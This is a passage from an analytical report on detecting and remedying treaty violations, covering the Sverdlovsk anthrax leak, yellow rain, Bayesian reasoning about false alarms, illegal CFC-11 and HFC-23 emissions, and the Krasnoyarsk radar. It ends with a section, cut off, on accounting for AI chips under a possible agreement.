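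Livestock also died of anthrax in six villages outside the city. All six lie along an extension of the strip, the farthest 50 kilometers from Compound 19. A single meat seller might have caused a cluster of human cases, but that would not explain why the cases line up with one day's wind and with the villages where sheep died.

The autopsies also pointed to inhalation. *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak* reports that all 42 bodies had the chest damage that inhaled anthrax causes, including bleeding and dead tissue in the lymph nodes that drain the lungs. Only nine had inflamed lymph nodes around the intestines, where an infection from meat would normally start. The photographs from 1988 were misleading because anthrax spreads through the whole body, so people who inhale it can also bleed in the intestines.

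One objection was that a leak should have killed many more people next to the compound than farther away. Meselson and colleagues answered that a drifting cloud widens as it thins. In their model, the dose along the center of the cloud fell by a factor of 40 between 0.3 and 3 kilometers from the source, but the total dose across its width fell by only a factor of 4. It was also puzzling that people kept falling ill for six weeks, but experiments with monkeys had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for that long before causing disease. The team could not explain why no patient was younger than 24.

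Meselson and colleagues estimated that only between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, somebody had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and not replaced it. The wind data had been in an American archive all along, but there was nothing to compare them with until someone could ask where the victims had been.

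The map also did not show what Compound 19 was doing with anthrax. Officials there said they had been improving a vaccine, which the treaty allows. The State Department's *Intelligence Assessment* records that in 1980 most members of a US intelligence committee saw a high probability that the site still had an active weapons program, but the State Department thought the evidence of current production was inadequate. *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) reports that senior defectors later described an enormous secret Soviet program. Their testimony is better evidence of a treaty violation than the map, which shows only where the anthrax came from.

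### Reports of poison from the sky

On September 13, 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced that the United States had physical evidence of toxin warfare in Southeast Asia. He accused the Soviet Union of supplying the toxins to its allies in Laos and Cambodia and of using them in Afghanistan.

Much of the evidence came from Hmong refugees in Thailand. The Hmong are an ethnic group from the highlands of Laos and neighboring countries, and many had fought on the American side in the Vietnam War. Refugees described aircraft releasing a yellow liquid that fell like rain, followed by vomiting, bleeding and death. By the end of 1981, there were reports of 260 attacks and at least 6,500 deaths in Laos alone. Refugees also handed in leaves and bark with yellow spots.

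The symptoms did not fit any known chemical weapon. In July 1981, Sharon Watson, a toxicologist at a US military medical intelligence center, suggested that they matched the effects of trichothecenes, poisons made by molds that grow on grain. A laboratory at the University of Minnesota soon reported trichothecenes in leaves and stems from Cambodia, and later in blood and urine from people who said they had survived attacks.

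The early interviews had serious flaws. Meselson and Robinson (2008) recount in *The Yellow Rain Affair* that an Army team spoke only to refugees whom its Hmong interpreters had picked as eyewitnesses, and that its questionnaire began by asking about their health before "this incident." The interpreters' selection would have excluded anyone who doubted the stories.

In November 1983, the State and Defense Departments sent a joint team to Thailand to check the accounts of attacks. One man who had earlier claimed to have seen attacks "with his own eyes" now said that others had told him about them. A resistance leader who had spent eight years on the mountain where most of the attacks in Laos had supposedly taken place said he had never seen one. After two years, the team reported to Washington that the information was too incomplete or implausible to support a conclusion. *Yellow Rain* (Robinson,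 Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) reports that the government did not publish this finding and repeated the accusation in its 1987 report on Soviet compliance.

### Pollen

In January 1982, a scientist at Porton Down, Britain's chemical defense laboratory, put some yellow rain under a microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. Laboratories in several countries examined at least 100 yellow samples and found the same thing every time. American officials responded that the Soviets had added the pollen to help the toxin lodge in victims' lungs, and Watson called it a "very clever mixture."

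A factory-made mixture should have been much the same throughout, but Joan Nowicke, a pollen expert at the Smithsonian Institution, found that no two spots contained the same combination of pollen, even on the same leaf. The pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia. The grains were also hollow, as they are after a bee has digested the contents. Thomas Seeley, a Yale biologist who had studied honeybees in Thailand, concluded that the spots were bee droppings.

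No Western scientist knew whether the region's bees defecated in groups large enough to look like rain. In March 1984, Seeley, Meselson and a Thai bee expert saw a swarm near Chiang Mai defecate for several minutes. The bees, which were too high to see easily, left hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more. Villagers in eastern China had feared poison from similar yellow showers in 1976, and Chinese scientists had traced those to bees too.

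The chemists who noticed the extra CFC-11 looked for innocent causes before publishing. When Haig made his accusation, nobody had yet examined the yellow spots closely enough to recognize the pollen in them.

Bee droppings could explain the spots but not the toxins. Meselson had proposed that refugees were eating moldy food, which would put trichothecenes in their blood without any attack. But *The 'Bee Feces' Theory Undone* (Kucewicz, 1985) reports that Meselson sent food and bee droppings from Thailand to laboratories in Canada and Britain, and all the results were negative. If the toxins were not in the food either, the main possibilities left were that somebody had used them as a weapon or that the laboratory that reported them had made a mistake.

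### Could the laboratory have been wrong?

The Minnesota laboratory had worked with large amounts of trichothecenes for years and was looking for traces as small as a few parts per billion, so a little residue on glassware could have produced a positive result. Laboratories usually guard against this by testing control samples, which should contain none of the substance, in the same way and at the same time. If the controls test positive, the method is producing false positives.

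The control results are still in dispute. Meselson and Robinson cite an internal military report from 1987 that listed 24 positives among 146 controls. But Katz and Singer wrote in *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?* (2007) that every control was negative, and that 146 was the number of alleged victims tested, 26 of whom were positive. The matching totals suggest that one account mislabeled a group. Nobody can repeat the tests, because the samples no longer exist.

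The results from other laboratories are clearer. The US Army's chemical laboratory in Maryland tested 251 environmental samples from alleged attacks and found no trichothecenes. Porton Down found none in about 70 samples, and Swedish and French defense laboratories also found none. In one sample from Laos, Minnesota had reported 143 parts per million of a trichothecene called T-2, its highest reading from any alleged attack. The Army and Porton Down each tested part of the same sample and found no T-2, although their methods should have detected a few parts per million.

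Watson and others argued that the toxins had broken down before the second round of tests. A US Navy researcher found that trichothecenes disappear from the surface of a leaf in less than a week. But the sample from Laos took seven months to reach Minnesota, so if the toxin decayed that quickly, the tests there should not have found it either. The blood tests have a similar problem. When Army scientists injected monkeys with T-2, its main breakdown product was a useful sign of poisoning for only about six hours, and most refugees from Laos had walked for weeks before anyone took their blood.

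The samples also had no reliable chain of custody, a documented record of everyone who held a sample between collection and testing. In one case, resistance fighters said they had scraped yellow powder off leaves in Laos. They gave it to an American at a refugee camp, who gave it to an ABC News crew, who took it to a laboratory in New Jersey. Anyone along the way could have contaminated or replaced it, even by accident.

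Many people, including the KGB, had handled the evidence from Sverdlovsk too, but the investigators could compare records from different people. Of the 66 gravestones they inspected in the section for anthrax victims, 61 had names on the compensation list, and the other five were illegible or had lost their nameplates. All but one of the 42 people in the autopsy notes were on the list as well. Investigators of a disease outbreak can now also compare the bacteria's whole genome with a database to identify or exclude possible sources (Medical Xpress, 2016).

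The United States made some of the same mistakes in August 1998, when it destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles. The public evidence that the factory was making ingredients for nerve gas was a single soil sample that agents had collected nearby, and it failed to persuade most of the world. Tucker notes that the government had no control samples, no confirmation from a laboratory in a neutral country and no verified chain of custody.

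### What the defenders still argue

The United States has never withdrawn the yellow rain accusation. Katz and Singer make the most thorough case that some attacks were real, using more than 8,500 pages of declassified documents. They point out that bees cannot explain reports of artillery shells, of red or green smoke, or of attacks in Afghanistan, where no one has seen this behavior in bees. Some samples that tested positive for T-2 contained no pollen. Between 1979 and 1982, refugees' reports agreed with other intelligence, such as known battles and flight paths, more than 60 percent of the time.

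Katz and Singer sorted the evidence into 12 blocks, then scored how reliable each block was and how well it supported each explanation. On a scale up to 10, deliberate attacks averaged 7.6, natural causes 5.4 and fabrication 3. They had tried the method on Sverdlovsk, where it correctly pointed to the military laboratory, and on some Sherlock Holmes stories. They concluded that attacks with chemical or toxin weapons had taken place, but could not say what the agent was or who was responsible.

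The scoring overstates the case for attacks. Several blocks, including the interviews, the list of attacks and the comparison between countries, depend largely on the same refugee accounts, so one unreliable source can count three times. The list of possible explanations omits laboratory contamination. The match between reported attacks and battles is also weak evidence, since villagers who mistook smoke or blast injuries for poison would have done so where there was fighting. Interpreting the 60 percent requires knowing how often a randomly chosen village and date would have matched a battle.

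Other expected evidence never turned up. Nobody recovered a chemical munition from any of the hundreds of alleged attacks. A retired CIA officer recalled that his colleagues questioned hundreds of Vietnamese soldiers and none knew of any such weapon. In 1991, Robert Gates, then the nominee for CIA director, acknowledged that the agency's allegation about Afghanistan had been false.

The specific claim about Soviet trichothecenes therefore has very little evidence left. Ruling out all use of chemicals is harder. Meselson and Robinson accept that troops used riot-control agents such as tear gas, and Tucker thinks an unidentified incapacitating chemical could have been involved.

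### How much should an alarm change one's mind?

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. In words, the probability that a site is in breach after an alarm is the share of all alarms that come from real breaches. If B means that the site is in breach and A means that the test gives an alarm, then

P(B | A) = P(A | B) × P(B) ÷ [P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B)]

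The vertical bar means "given." P(B) is the probability of a breach before the test, usually called the prior or the base rate. P(A | B) is the chance that the test detects a real breach, and P(A | not B) is its false alarm rate.

Suppose that a country has 1,000 candidate sites and that one of them is in breach. An analyst has a test that detects 90 percent of breaches and gives a false alarm at 2 percent of innocent sites. If the analyst tests every site, the 999 innocent ones will produce about 20 false alarms (0.02 × 999). The guilty one adds 0.9 alarms on average, so there will be about 21 alarms, and either one or none of them will be real. The probability that any particular alarm is real is

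0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 19.98) = 0.043

or about 4 percent. The test sounds accurate, but innocent sites are so much more common that they produce nearly all the alarms.

Even a test that caught every breach would raise the probability only to 4.8 percent. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2 percent to 0.2 percent instead would raise it to 31 percent.

### Adding a second test

It is easier to combine several pieces of evidence by using odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. Bayes' rule then becomes

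odds after = odds before × P(A | B) ÷ P(A | not B)

The last part, called the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the evidence is if there is a breach than if there isn't. For the test above, it is 0.90 ÷ 0.02, or 45. The odds of a breach start at 1 to 999 and rise to 45 to 999, a probability of 4 percent, as before.

Suppose the analyst then checks the 21 suspicious sites with a second test of the same accuracy, which uses a different kind of evidence and makes unrelated errors. For a site that fails both tests, the odds of a breach multiply by 45 again to become 2,025 to 999, or a 67 percent chance. On average, only 0.4 false alarms remain. However, the real breach must now set off both tests, which lowers the chance of detecting it from 90 percent to 81 percent.

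| Alarms at the same site | Probability of a breach | Chance of catching the real one |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.1% | – |
| One | 4% | 90% |
| Two | 67% | 81% |
| Three | 99% | 73% |

If a certain type of factory causes false alarms in both tests, so that the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about ten innocent sites will remain, and a site that sets off both alarms has only a 7.5 percent chance of being guilty. Repeating the yellow rain analysis in Minnesota with the same glassware would have been a similarly weak second test, which is why the results from other laboratories mattered so much.

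Control samples provide an estimate of the false alarm rate, which is needed to calculate the likelihood ratio. Minnesota reported toxins in nearly 40 percent of about 80 blood and urine samples from alleged victims. If 24 of 146 controls (about 16 percent) were also positive, the likelihood ratio is only about 2.4. Someone who had thought there was a 10 percent chance of toxin attacks should then raise that to about 21 percent. If all the controls were negative, as Katz and Singer believe, the same results from the alleged victims would be far stronger evidence.

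The prior is often the hardest number to agree on. The example assumed a known base rate for its 1,000 sites, but nobody knows how often governments hold secret nuclear tests, which is one reason experts still disagree about the Lop Nur tremor and the Vela flash. A correct tip, like the one about Natanz, raises the prior. If it narrows the 1,000 sites to 20, a single alarm means a 70 percent chance of a breach, slightly higher than the chance after two alarms without the tip.

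How probable a violation needs to be depends on what a government plans to do about it. A 4 percent probability may justify buying another satellite image. Tucker suggests that evidence making a violation more likely than not could justify publicly expressing concern or requesting a challenge inspection, whereas sanctions need something closer to the proof a criminal court requires. By that standard, the 67 percent from two independent tests would be enough to request an inspection but not to impose sanctions. Douglas Feith, a former Reagan administration official, argued that waiting for scientific proof about yellow rain would have put thousands of lives at risk. That is a good reason to investigate quickly, but Haig had gone further and announced a conclusion.

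## What governments did once a breach was known

Even when there is good evidence of a violation, usually only the government in charge of the territory can end it by shutting the factory or tearing down the building. China closed illegal CFC-11 workshops within months of the first public accusation, and emissions were back to their earlier level by 2019. The Soviet Union took six years to admit that a radar station in Siberia broke a treaty. Emissions of another industrial gas, HFC-23, remain well above what countries report, almost seven years after scientists pointed out the gap.

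### Who was using CFC-11

Within weeks of the May 2018 paper, reporters and campaigners had found companies that used CFC-11.

The New York Times' *In a high-stakes environmental whodunit, many clues point to China* describes a visit to Xingfu, a town in Shandong province with about 1,700 businesses that make cooking and refrigeration equipment. Zhang Wenbo, the owner of a refrigerator factory, said small manufacturers had chosen the cheaper foam ingredient to survive. Moments later, four officials walked in and ordered the factory closed.

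The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, bought chemicals from Chinese sellers online and had them tested. Its report *Blowing It* (2018) presented evidence that 18 companies in ten provinces used CFC-11 to make foam. Traders told the group that most of the industry did the same. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) reports that EIA used these accounts to estimate that China had emitted between 10,307 and 12,165 tonnes of CFC-11 a year from 2012 to 2017. That is the right order of magnitude, but the estimate depends on what sellers said about their competitors. The air measurements later indicated that emissions from eastern China alone had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year.

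Two environmental policies had made the banned gas, CFC-11, attractive again. China required better insulation in buildings, which raised demand for foam, while also reducing the supply of HCFC-141b, the main legal ingredient. HCFC-141b became expensive, and some foam makers went back to CFC-11.

Provincial officials in Shandong, China, had good evidence of illegal production well before the atmospheric scientists did. One plant that closed in 2012 had made 1,100 tons of CFC-11 in 11 months, more than twice what all governments together were reporting for a year. The province closed 15 illegal makers of CFC-11 and a similar chemical between 2013 and 2015, and a provincial office wrote in 2016 of "quite vigorous illegal production."

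### China's denial and its inspections

EIA gave the Chinese authorities the names of 19 companies in June and early July 2018, then handed out its report at a meeting of the Montreal Protocol's members in Vienna. The Chinese delegate denounced "baseless accusations" from unreliable sources on social media. By then, officials had cleared nine of the companies, were awaiting test results on one and were still investigating the other nine. In August, the Chinese embassy in London said that 12 were clear, one had CFC-11 and six were still under investigation, according to EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production*.

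A clean result was limited evidence of compliance, because the companies may have heard about the accusation before the inspectors arrived, and an inspection shows only what is in the tanks that day. In November, EIA's *Tip of the Iceberg* reported that independent laboratories had found CFC-11 in foam samples from companies EIA had investigated.

China acted on the report even while disputing it. Its own account appears in *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), which the UN Environment Programme circulated without editing. Between August and October 2018, inspectors visited 1,172 companies and tested products at 394 of them with portable detectors. Six companies paid fines totaling 1.4 million yuan, or about $34,000 each. Yang reports that ten companies had CFC-11 in their products, the number China announced in November 2018. The lower figure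 of six probably reflects laboratory retests. A second campaign in the summer of 2019 covered 656 companies in 11 provinces. Inspectors tested products at 322 and found suspicious samples at 37, a higher rate than the year before. They may have chosen their targets better, or the detectors may have given more false alarms.

Inspectors found only three places that made the gas, all of them hidden inside other businesses:

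- a workshop behind a seafood processor in Dandong, Liaoning province, with 145 tons of the raw material, carbon tetrachloride, and no production records
- an idle machinery plant in Mengzhou, Henan province, with 29.9 tons of CFC-11
- an idle resin plant in Bo'ai County, also in Henan, with 13 tons of CFC-11

These sites cannot account for what the stations had measured. Because much of the gas stays in the foam, foam makers were probably using 14,000 to 28,000 extra tonnes of CFC-11 a year. Making that much would have taken one to two dozen plants producing at the rate of the one that closed in 2012. Inside Climate News' *Scientists Track a Banned Climate Pollutant's Mysterious Rise to East China* reports that the scientists who traced the emissions to eastern China said the two sites known at the time were too small to explain them. Either the inspectors missed most of the producers or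 those producers had already stopped.

China had more control over the raw material, because only 16 companies in the country produced carbon tetrachloride as a by-product, while thousands made foam. From June 2019, the environment ministry kept inspectors at all 16 every day, in two-week shifts, to follow the chemical from production to sale. It also ordered the companies to install meters that continuously report their output. Legal producers of a related chemical set up a hotline and offered between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan for information about illegal production.

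The ministry also had to clarify its rules. In September 2019, it issued a legal opinion that the ban on producing chemicals without a permit applied to those already phased out, for which no permits existed. China raised the penalties in 2024.

### Did the accusation bring emissions down?

The two stations whose measurements had traced the gas to eastern China also recorded its decline. The region emitted about 5,000 ± 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in 2019, which was 10,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year less than in 2014–2017 and also below the 7,200 tonnes a year of 2008–2012. These figures come from a recalculation that raised the earlier estimates somewhat. Montzka and colleagues found in 2021 that worldwide emissions had dropped by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000. Eastern China accounts for roughly half or more of that drop. The location of the rest is uncertain, as it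 is for the rest of the earlier increase.

Some of this seems to have begun before the 2018 papers and reports appeared. Eastern China's emissions of carbon tetrachloride and of CFC-12, a gas that factories often make together with CFC-11, began to fall one to two years before its CFC-11 emissions did, which suggests that production was already declining in 2017 and 2018. The extra emissions became public only in May 2018. Zhang told The New York Times that officials had first warned the town's factories in 2017, and in January 2018 the national government tightened its controls on carbon tetrachloride.

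Most likely, a local crackdown started for unrelated reasons, and international attention then spread it to every province and kept it going. Nobody can say how much production would have continued without that attention. Some producers may also have shut down quietly once they saw that the government was serious, which would explain why inspectors found so few.

Some of the illegal gas has not escaped yet. Foam and other products in eastern China may have held up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 in 2019 than before the violation. Scientists will publish their next full assessment of the ozone layer at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

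### No finding against China

The Vienna meeting in July 2018 put CFC-11 on its agenda at the European Union's request, less than two months after the first paper. Samoa's delegate said that cheating by large producers would waste the efforts of small island states. The protocol's Multilateral Fund helps developing countries switch to other chemicals, and Japan warned that it might struggle to keep contributing if some of those countries were still making the old ones. China had received more from the fund than any other country.

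UPI's *China to beef up CFC inspections as UN investigates illegal emissions* reported that the members would not punish anyone until EIA's findings were independently verified. In November 2018, they met again in Quito, asked their scientific and technical panels to keep investigating, and called on all members to ensure that the phase-out lasted. Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production* noted that the decision involved the Multilateral Fund, which left room for financial penalties, but none followed. At the meeting, China described its inspections and said that its monitoring system for these chemicals was "extremely weak".

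The members never formally found China in non-compliance over CFC-11. Ozone Secretariat's *Non-compliance by individual parties* lists the relevant decisions through 2025, and the only one about China concerns other chemicals that it used in 2004. China had reported using 20.539 tonnes, weighted by the damage they do to ozone, against a limit of 20.5336. In Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVII/30*, the members presumed a violation over the 5.4-kilogram difference, which was less than a millionth of eastern China's extra CFC-11 emissions. They asked China for an explanation and a plan, and warned that other countries might cut off its supply.

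The contrast probably arises because the procedure compares a country's reported figures with its limits. In 2005 China had reported a figure above its limit. Illegal workshops report nothing, so China's official CFC-11 production never exceeded its limit. Air measurements could show that the official figure was wrong, but they could not replace it.

This leniency may have helped, because a government facing a formal finding might have spent months contesting it. China invited EIA to discuss enforcement only months after calling the group's report baseless. Yang thinks China's inspections, press conferences and detailed reports reassured the other members, which allowed it to avoid formal blame and a penalty. But the atmospheric scientist Andreas Stohl warned, in comments to Inside Climate News, that other countries might copy a violation that had no consequences.

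### The stations that nobody has built

The members also knew they had been lucky with the location of the Korean and Japanese stations. In 2019, they asked their scientific panel to identify gaps in the monitoring network, and in 2024 they approved $400,000 to assess possible sites for new stations. A working group discussed pilot sites in July 2026, according to IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations. But the Ozone Secretariat reported that at the November 2026 meeting in Kigali, the members could not agree on matters such as how countries would host the stations, and adopted no decision.

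China had planned to start building monitoring stations in 2021 and to begin measurements in 2022. In 2024, Yang still wrote that China needed to develop a national network. So more than eight years after the first CFC-11 paper, a similar violation in an unmonitored region might again show up only in the global total.

### A gas that factories say they destroy

HFC-23 is an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for plastics. It doesn't harm the ozone layer, but one tonne warms the climate as much as nearly 15,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol requires countries that have joined it to destroy HFC-23 "to the extent practicable" from 2020. China joined in 2021.

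The simplest remedy is to burn the gas at the factory. An earlier UN program gave producers carbon credits for doing this, and Yang says it led some to make extra HFC-23 to burn. China later ran its own program, which paid less. Inside Climate News (2021) cites reports, verified by the World Bank, that eleven Chinese producers in this program eliminated 98 percent of their emissions.

A team led by the atmospheric chemist Kieran Stanley calculated in 2020 that if China and India had cut their emissions as reported, the world total should have fallen by 87 percent between 2014 and 2017. Air measurements showed that it rose instead, reaching 15,900 ± 900 tonnes in 2018, the highest on record. One possible reason is that China's program covered only older plants. Ten companies had built new HCFC-22 capacity since April 2015 or were building it. The producers may also have destroyed less than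 they said, or some may have been making HCFC-22 without reporting it.

Emissions calculated from air measurements peaked at about 17,300 tonnes in 2019 and fell to about 14,000 in 2023, still several times what countries reported. In September 2026, a Chinese vice-minister said China had destroyed 17,000 tonnes of HFC-23 a year over the previous five years, according to *La Chine dépasse ses objectifs de réduction des gaz à effet de serre* (张, 2026). Even if this is true, emissions could still be high, because they also depend on how much HFC-23 factories generate. If factories burn 17,000 tonnes, 3,000 escape when they generate 20,000, and 10,000 escape when they generate 27,000.

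The members' response to HFC-23 has been much weaker than their response to CFC-11. In 2024, the United States proposed a decision on HFC-23 and China submitted a rival draft. The result only encouraged "relevant" countries to look into possible underreporting, according to NRDC, an American environmental group. The gap between measured and reported emissions was among the more contentious subjects at the 2025 meeting covered by IISD. In November 2026, the members encouraged countries to share emissions estimates voluntarily and asked the scientists for more analysis.

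The difference is partly legal, because making CFC-11 was forbidden outright, whereas a country that releases HFC-23 can argue that destroying more was not practicable. HFC-23 is also harder to investigate from outside. EIA could buy CFC-11 because foam makers wanted it and traders advertised it. Few people want to buy HFC-23, and investigators posing as buyers cannot detect a factory that vents it at night.

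### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In mid-1983, American satellites photographed a phased-array radar under construction north of Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. Work had started in about 1979. This type of radar steers its beam electronically and can follow many objects at once. One part of the complex was 479 feet long, according to *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a press clipping in the CIA's files.

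The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defenses against nuclear missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. A radar deep inside the country could track incoming warheads over land it might help defend and direct interceptors at them. Large radars take much longer to build than interceptors, so a ban on inland radars would give the other side years of warning before a country could have a nationwide defense.

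The Krasnoyarsk radar was more than 450 miles from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and faced northeast across Siberia. Both facts were visible from orbit. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, a use the treaty allowed anywhere. American analysts did not believe this, because the building closely resembled known Soviet early-warning radars and faced the horizon, where missiles would appear.

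According to *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000), the United States made the accusation in 1983, and most earlier American complaints about the treaty had concerned gray areas. This one was much clearer. Robert McNamara, George Kennan and other prominent supporters of arms control, who disagreed with President Ronald Reagan on many issues, also said publicly that the radar was a violation, according to Arms Control Wonk (2019).

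Soviet officials privately agreed that the radar contradicted the treaty. On December 24, 1986, Vitaly Katayev, an arms control specialist on the Communist Party's staff, wrote that it "indeed contradicts" the treaty because it faced inward. In the same note, which George Washington University has published, he wrote that the Americans were disputing the Soviet explanation that the radar was for tracking objects in space. The government kept using that explanation.

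In September 1987, Moscow let three Democratic members of Congress, Thomas Downey, Bob Carr and Jim Moody, visit the unfinished radar site with several experts and a journalist. They saw ordinary, rather poor construction with no protection against a nuclear attack, and doubted that a radar meant to direct a battle would be built that way. This undercut the most alarming American theory, that the Soviet Union was preparing a nationwide missile defense. The radar still violated the treaty, however, because the rule concerned its position and direction, which satellites had established four years earlier.

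Moscow still denied a violation, but in July 1988 it offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would commit to the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. It also complained about American radars in Greenland and England. That August, Washington said it had been demanding the radar's removal for more than five years, including in the Standing Consultative Commission, the body the treaty had set up for such disputes (FAS, 1988). In October, the Soviet government announced it would turn the site into an international center for space research.

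By then the argument was largely about embarrassment. In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*, an ambassador said the Americans were determined to make the Russians admit a major violation and the Russians were equally determined not to. The US State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* shows American officials looking for a solution that would let Moscow salvage part of its investment, perhaps by building a space facility on the site after removing the radar.

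The United States finally got the Soviet Union to agree to take down the radar by refusing to drop the matter. That refusal held up progress on other arms talks, as Asia Times describes, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted a treaty reducing long-range nuclear weapons. In September 1989, he promised President George H. W. Bush that he would take the radar down without conditions. That month, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told US Secretary of State James Baker that it was an early-warning radar and that convenience and cost had determined its location. In October, Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, which was the size of the Egyptian pyramids, had been "an open violation" of the treaty (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). In May 1990, Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* reported that demolition had just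 begun.

### How long each stage took

The table compares these cases with three from earlier sections. "Discovery" means the first good evidence that something was wrong, "attribution" means the first public evidence of who was responsible, and "remedy" means the point when the violation stopped or its removal began.

| Case | Breach to discovery | Discovery to attribution | Attribution to remedy | Outcome |
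|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 from eastern China | 3 years (2013–2016) | 2 years (2018) | 1 year (2019) | Emissions fell back, with no formal finding |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | About 4 years (1979–1983) | None | 7 years (1990) | Admission and demolition |
| Iran's undeclared uranium | 12 years (1991–2003) | None | None by 2006 | UN sanctions |
| Anthrax at Sverdlovsk | Under 1 year (1979–1980) | 12 years (1992) | Unclear | Admission, with no penalty |
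| Fishing in North Korean waters | Under 1 year (2017) | 3 years (2020) | Under 1 year | Fishing fell, perhaps because of the pandemic |
| HFC-23 | About 5 years (2015–2020) | Incomplete | None by late 2026 | Requests for voluntary data |

Several of the dates are debatable. If CFC-11 production began to fall in 2017, part of the remedy came before the public attribution. For HFC-23, the count starts when emissions should have begun to fall, although the treaty obligation came later. The table omits the Lop Nur tremor because nobody has shown that it was a violation.

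A building or a nuclear plant has an obvious owner, so governments needed no time to work out who was responsible at Krasnoyarsk or in Iran. This did not speed up the remedy, because the facilities belonged to states that wanted to keep them.

### What seems to have helped

Public evidence made denial harder. China could dismiss EIA's interviews but praised the air measurements, which involved scientists from several countries and data that others could check. At Krasnoyarsk, anyone who accepted the building's location could compare it with the text of the treaty. Yet the HFC-23 measurements are just as public and have had much less effect. Public evidence seems to work mainly when someone can then name a factory or a building.

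The cost of compliance only partly explains how quickly breaches ended. Foam makers had legal alternatives to CFC-11, and Beijing could close a few workshops without giving up anything it valued. The Soviet Union had to destroy an enormous, nearly finished radar, and resisted for years. These cases suggest that inexpensive remedies come sooner, but HFC-23 is a counterexample. Burning it is inexpensive for the amount of warming it prevents, but producers gain nothing by paying for it, and an outsider can't easily tell whether they have burned it.

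Treaty bodies had a mixed record. The Montreal Protocol's regular meetings gave EIA an audience and China a deadline. China completed its first inspection campaign shortly before the members met in Quito. The same meetings have discussed HFC-23 for years with little effect. The ABM Treaty's commission had only two members, so it could not reach any conclusion that the Soviet Union rejected. Moscow yielded because Gorbachev wanted a separate nuclear arms treaty. China's reputation and its support from the Multilateral Fund were also at stake, though nobody openly threatened either.

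A government finds it easier to admit a violation that it can blame on someone else. Chinese officials described hidden workshops and criminal suspects, and a consultant quoted in Dialogue Earth's *Ozone-depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty* called the production a one-off. Gorbachev could not blame the Krasnoyarsk radar on local criminals, but he had come to power six years after construction began and could treat it as his predecessors' mistake. Boris Yeltsin was in a similar position when he blamed the KGB and the military for Sverdlovsk. Venting of HFC-23 is harder to blame on others. About 50 companies dominate China's legal production of ozone-depleting chemicals, and Yang says that the government inspects them often, so widespread venting would reflect badly on the inspectors.

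Six cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, because four yes-or-no conditions have 16 possible combinations and most of those never occurred in this sample. The conditions also tend to occur together. The CFC-11 case had public evidence, a cheap remedy, an active treaty body and local offenders all at once, so its success is weak evidence for the importance of any one of them. The sample is also skewed, because it contains only violations that somebody discovered, and historians and journalists write more about those that ended in a confession or a scandal.

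HFC-23 emissions continued despite public measurements, an affordable remedy and a respected treaty body, so those three conditions together do not guarantee that emissions will stop. The cases here also do not show that a government will give way only under those conditions. The Soviet Union gave up an expensive, state-owned radar, although it took seven years and a change of leadership.

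## Counting AI chips to find the missing ones

The CFC-11 budget revealed illegal production before anyone knew where it was happening. Verifiers of an AI agreement could try a similar material balance with processors instead of gas:

chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips located − chips retired

The atmospheric chemists could measure the total amount of CFC-11 in the air directly by sampling it, but analysts counting the world's AI chips have to estimate each term in the count from company records. However, AI chips are far harder to make than CFC-11, which Chinese inspectors traced to places like a workshop behind a seafood processor, so only a few companies in the world would have to disclose their records.

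### Who makes AI chips

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei design most AI chips and depend on other companies to manufacture them. A factory prints the circuits onto a disc of silicon and cuts the disc into pieces called dies. Printing the finest circuits requires lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Advanced packaging then mounts the dies next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the dies from sitting idle.

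*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how concentrated this supply chain is. The table lists the main suppliers and the figures they publish.

| Step | Suppliers | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML only | Number of machines sold |
| Advanced dies | TSMC makes almost all | Revenue by manufacturing process |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Revenue, with occasional details |
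| Advanced packaging | TSMC dominates | Occasional remarks about capacity |

The most useful numbers are mostly private. Nvidia reports its data-center revenue, but not how many chips of each model it sold or a full list of buyers. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, does not publish how many dies it made for each customer.

An agreement could give verifiers access to these records, which would also let them check one supplier's records against another's. Every large AI chip needs several stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so if the three memory makers shipped far more stacks than the known chips could use, someone would have to explain the surplus, which might be a stockpile. *The H20 Problem*, by the Washington think tank IFP, reports that US plans to restrict exports of this memory leaked nearly six months before the restrictions took effect in December 2024, and that Huawei used the time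 to buy a year's supply.

Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory making leading AI chips would be too large and complex to hide today. China's own chip industry is the more serious gap in the count. The manufacturer SMIC makes AI dies for Huawei with older lithography machines, and outsiders have to estimate its output without help from the suppliers in the table.

### What the published balance shows

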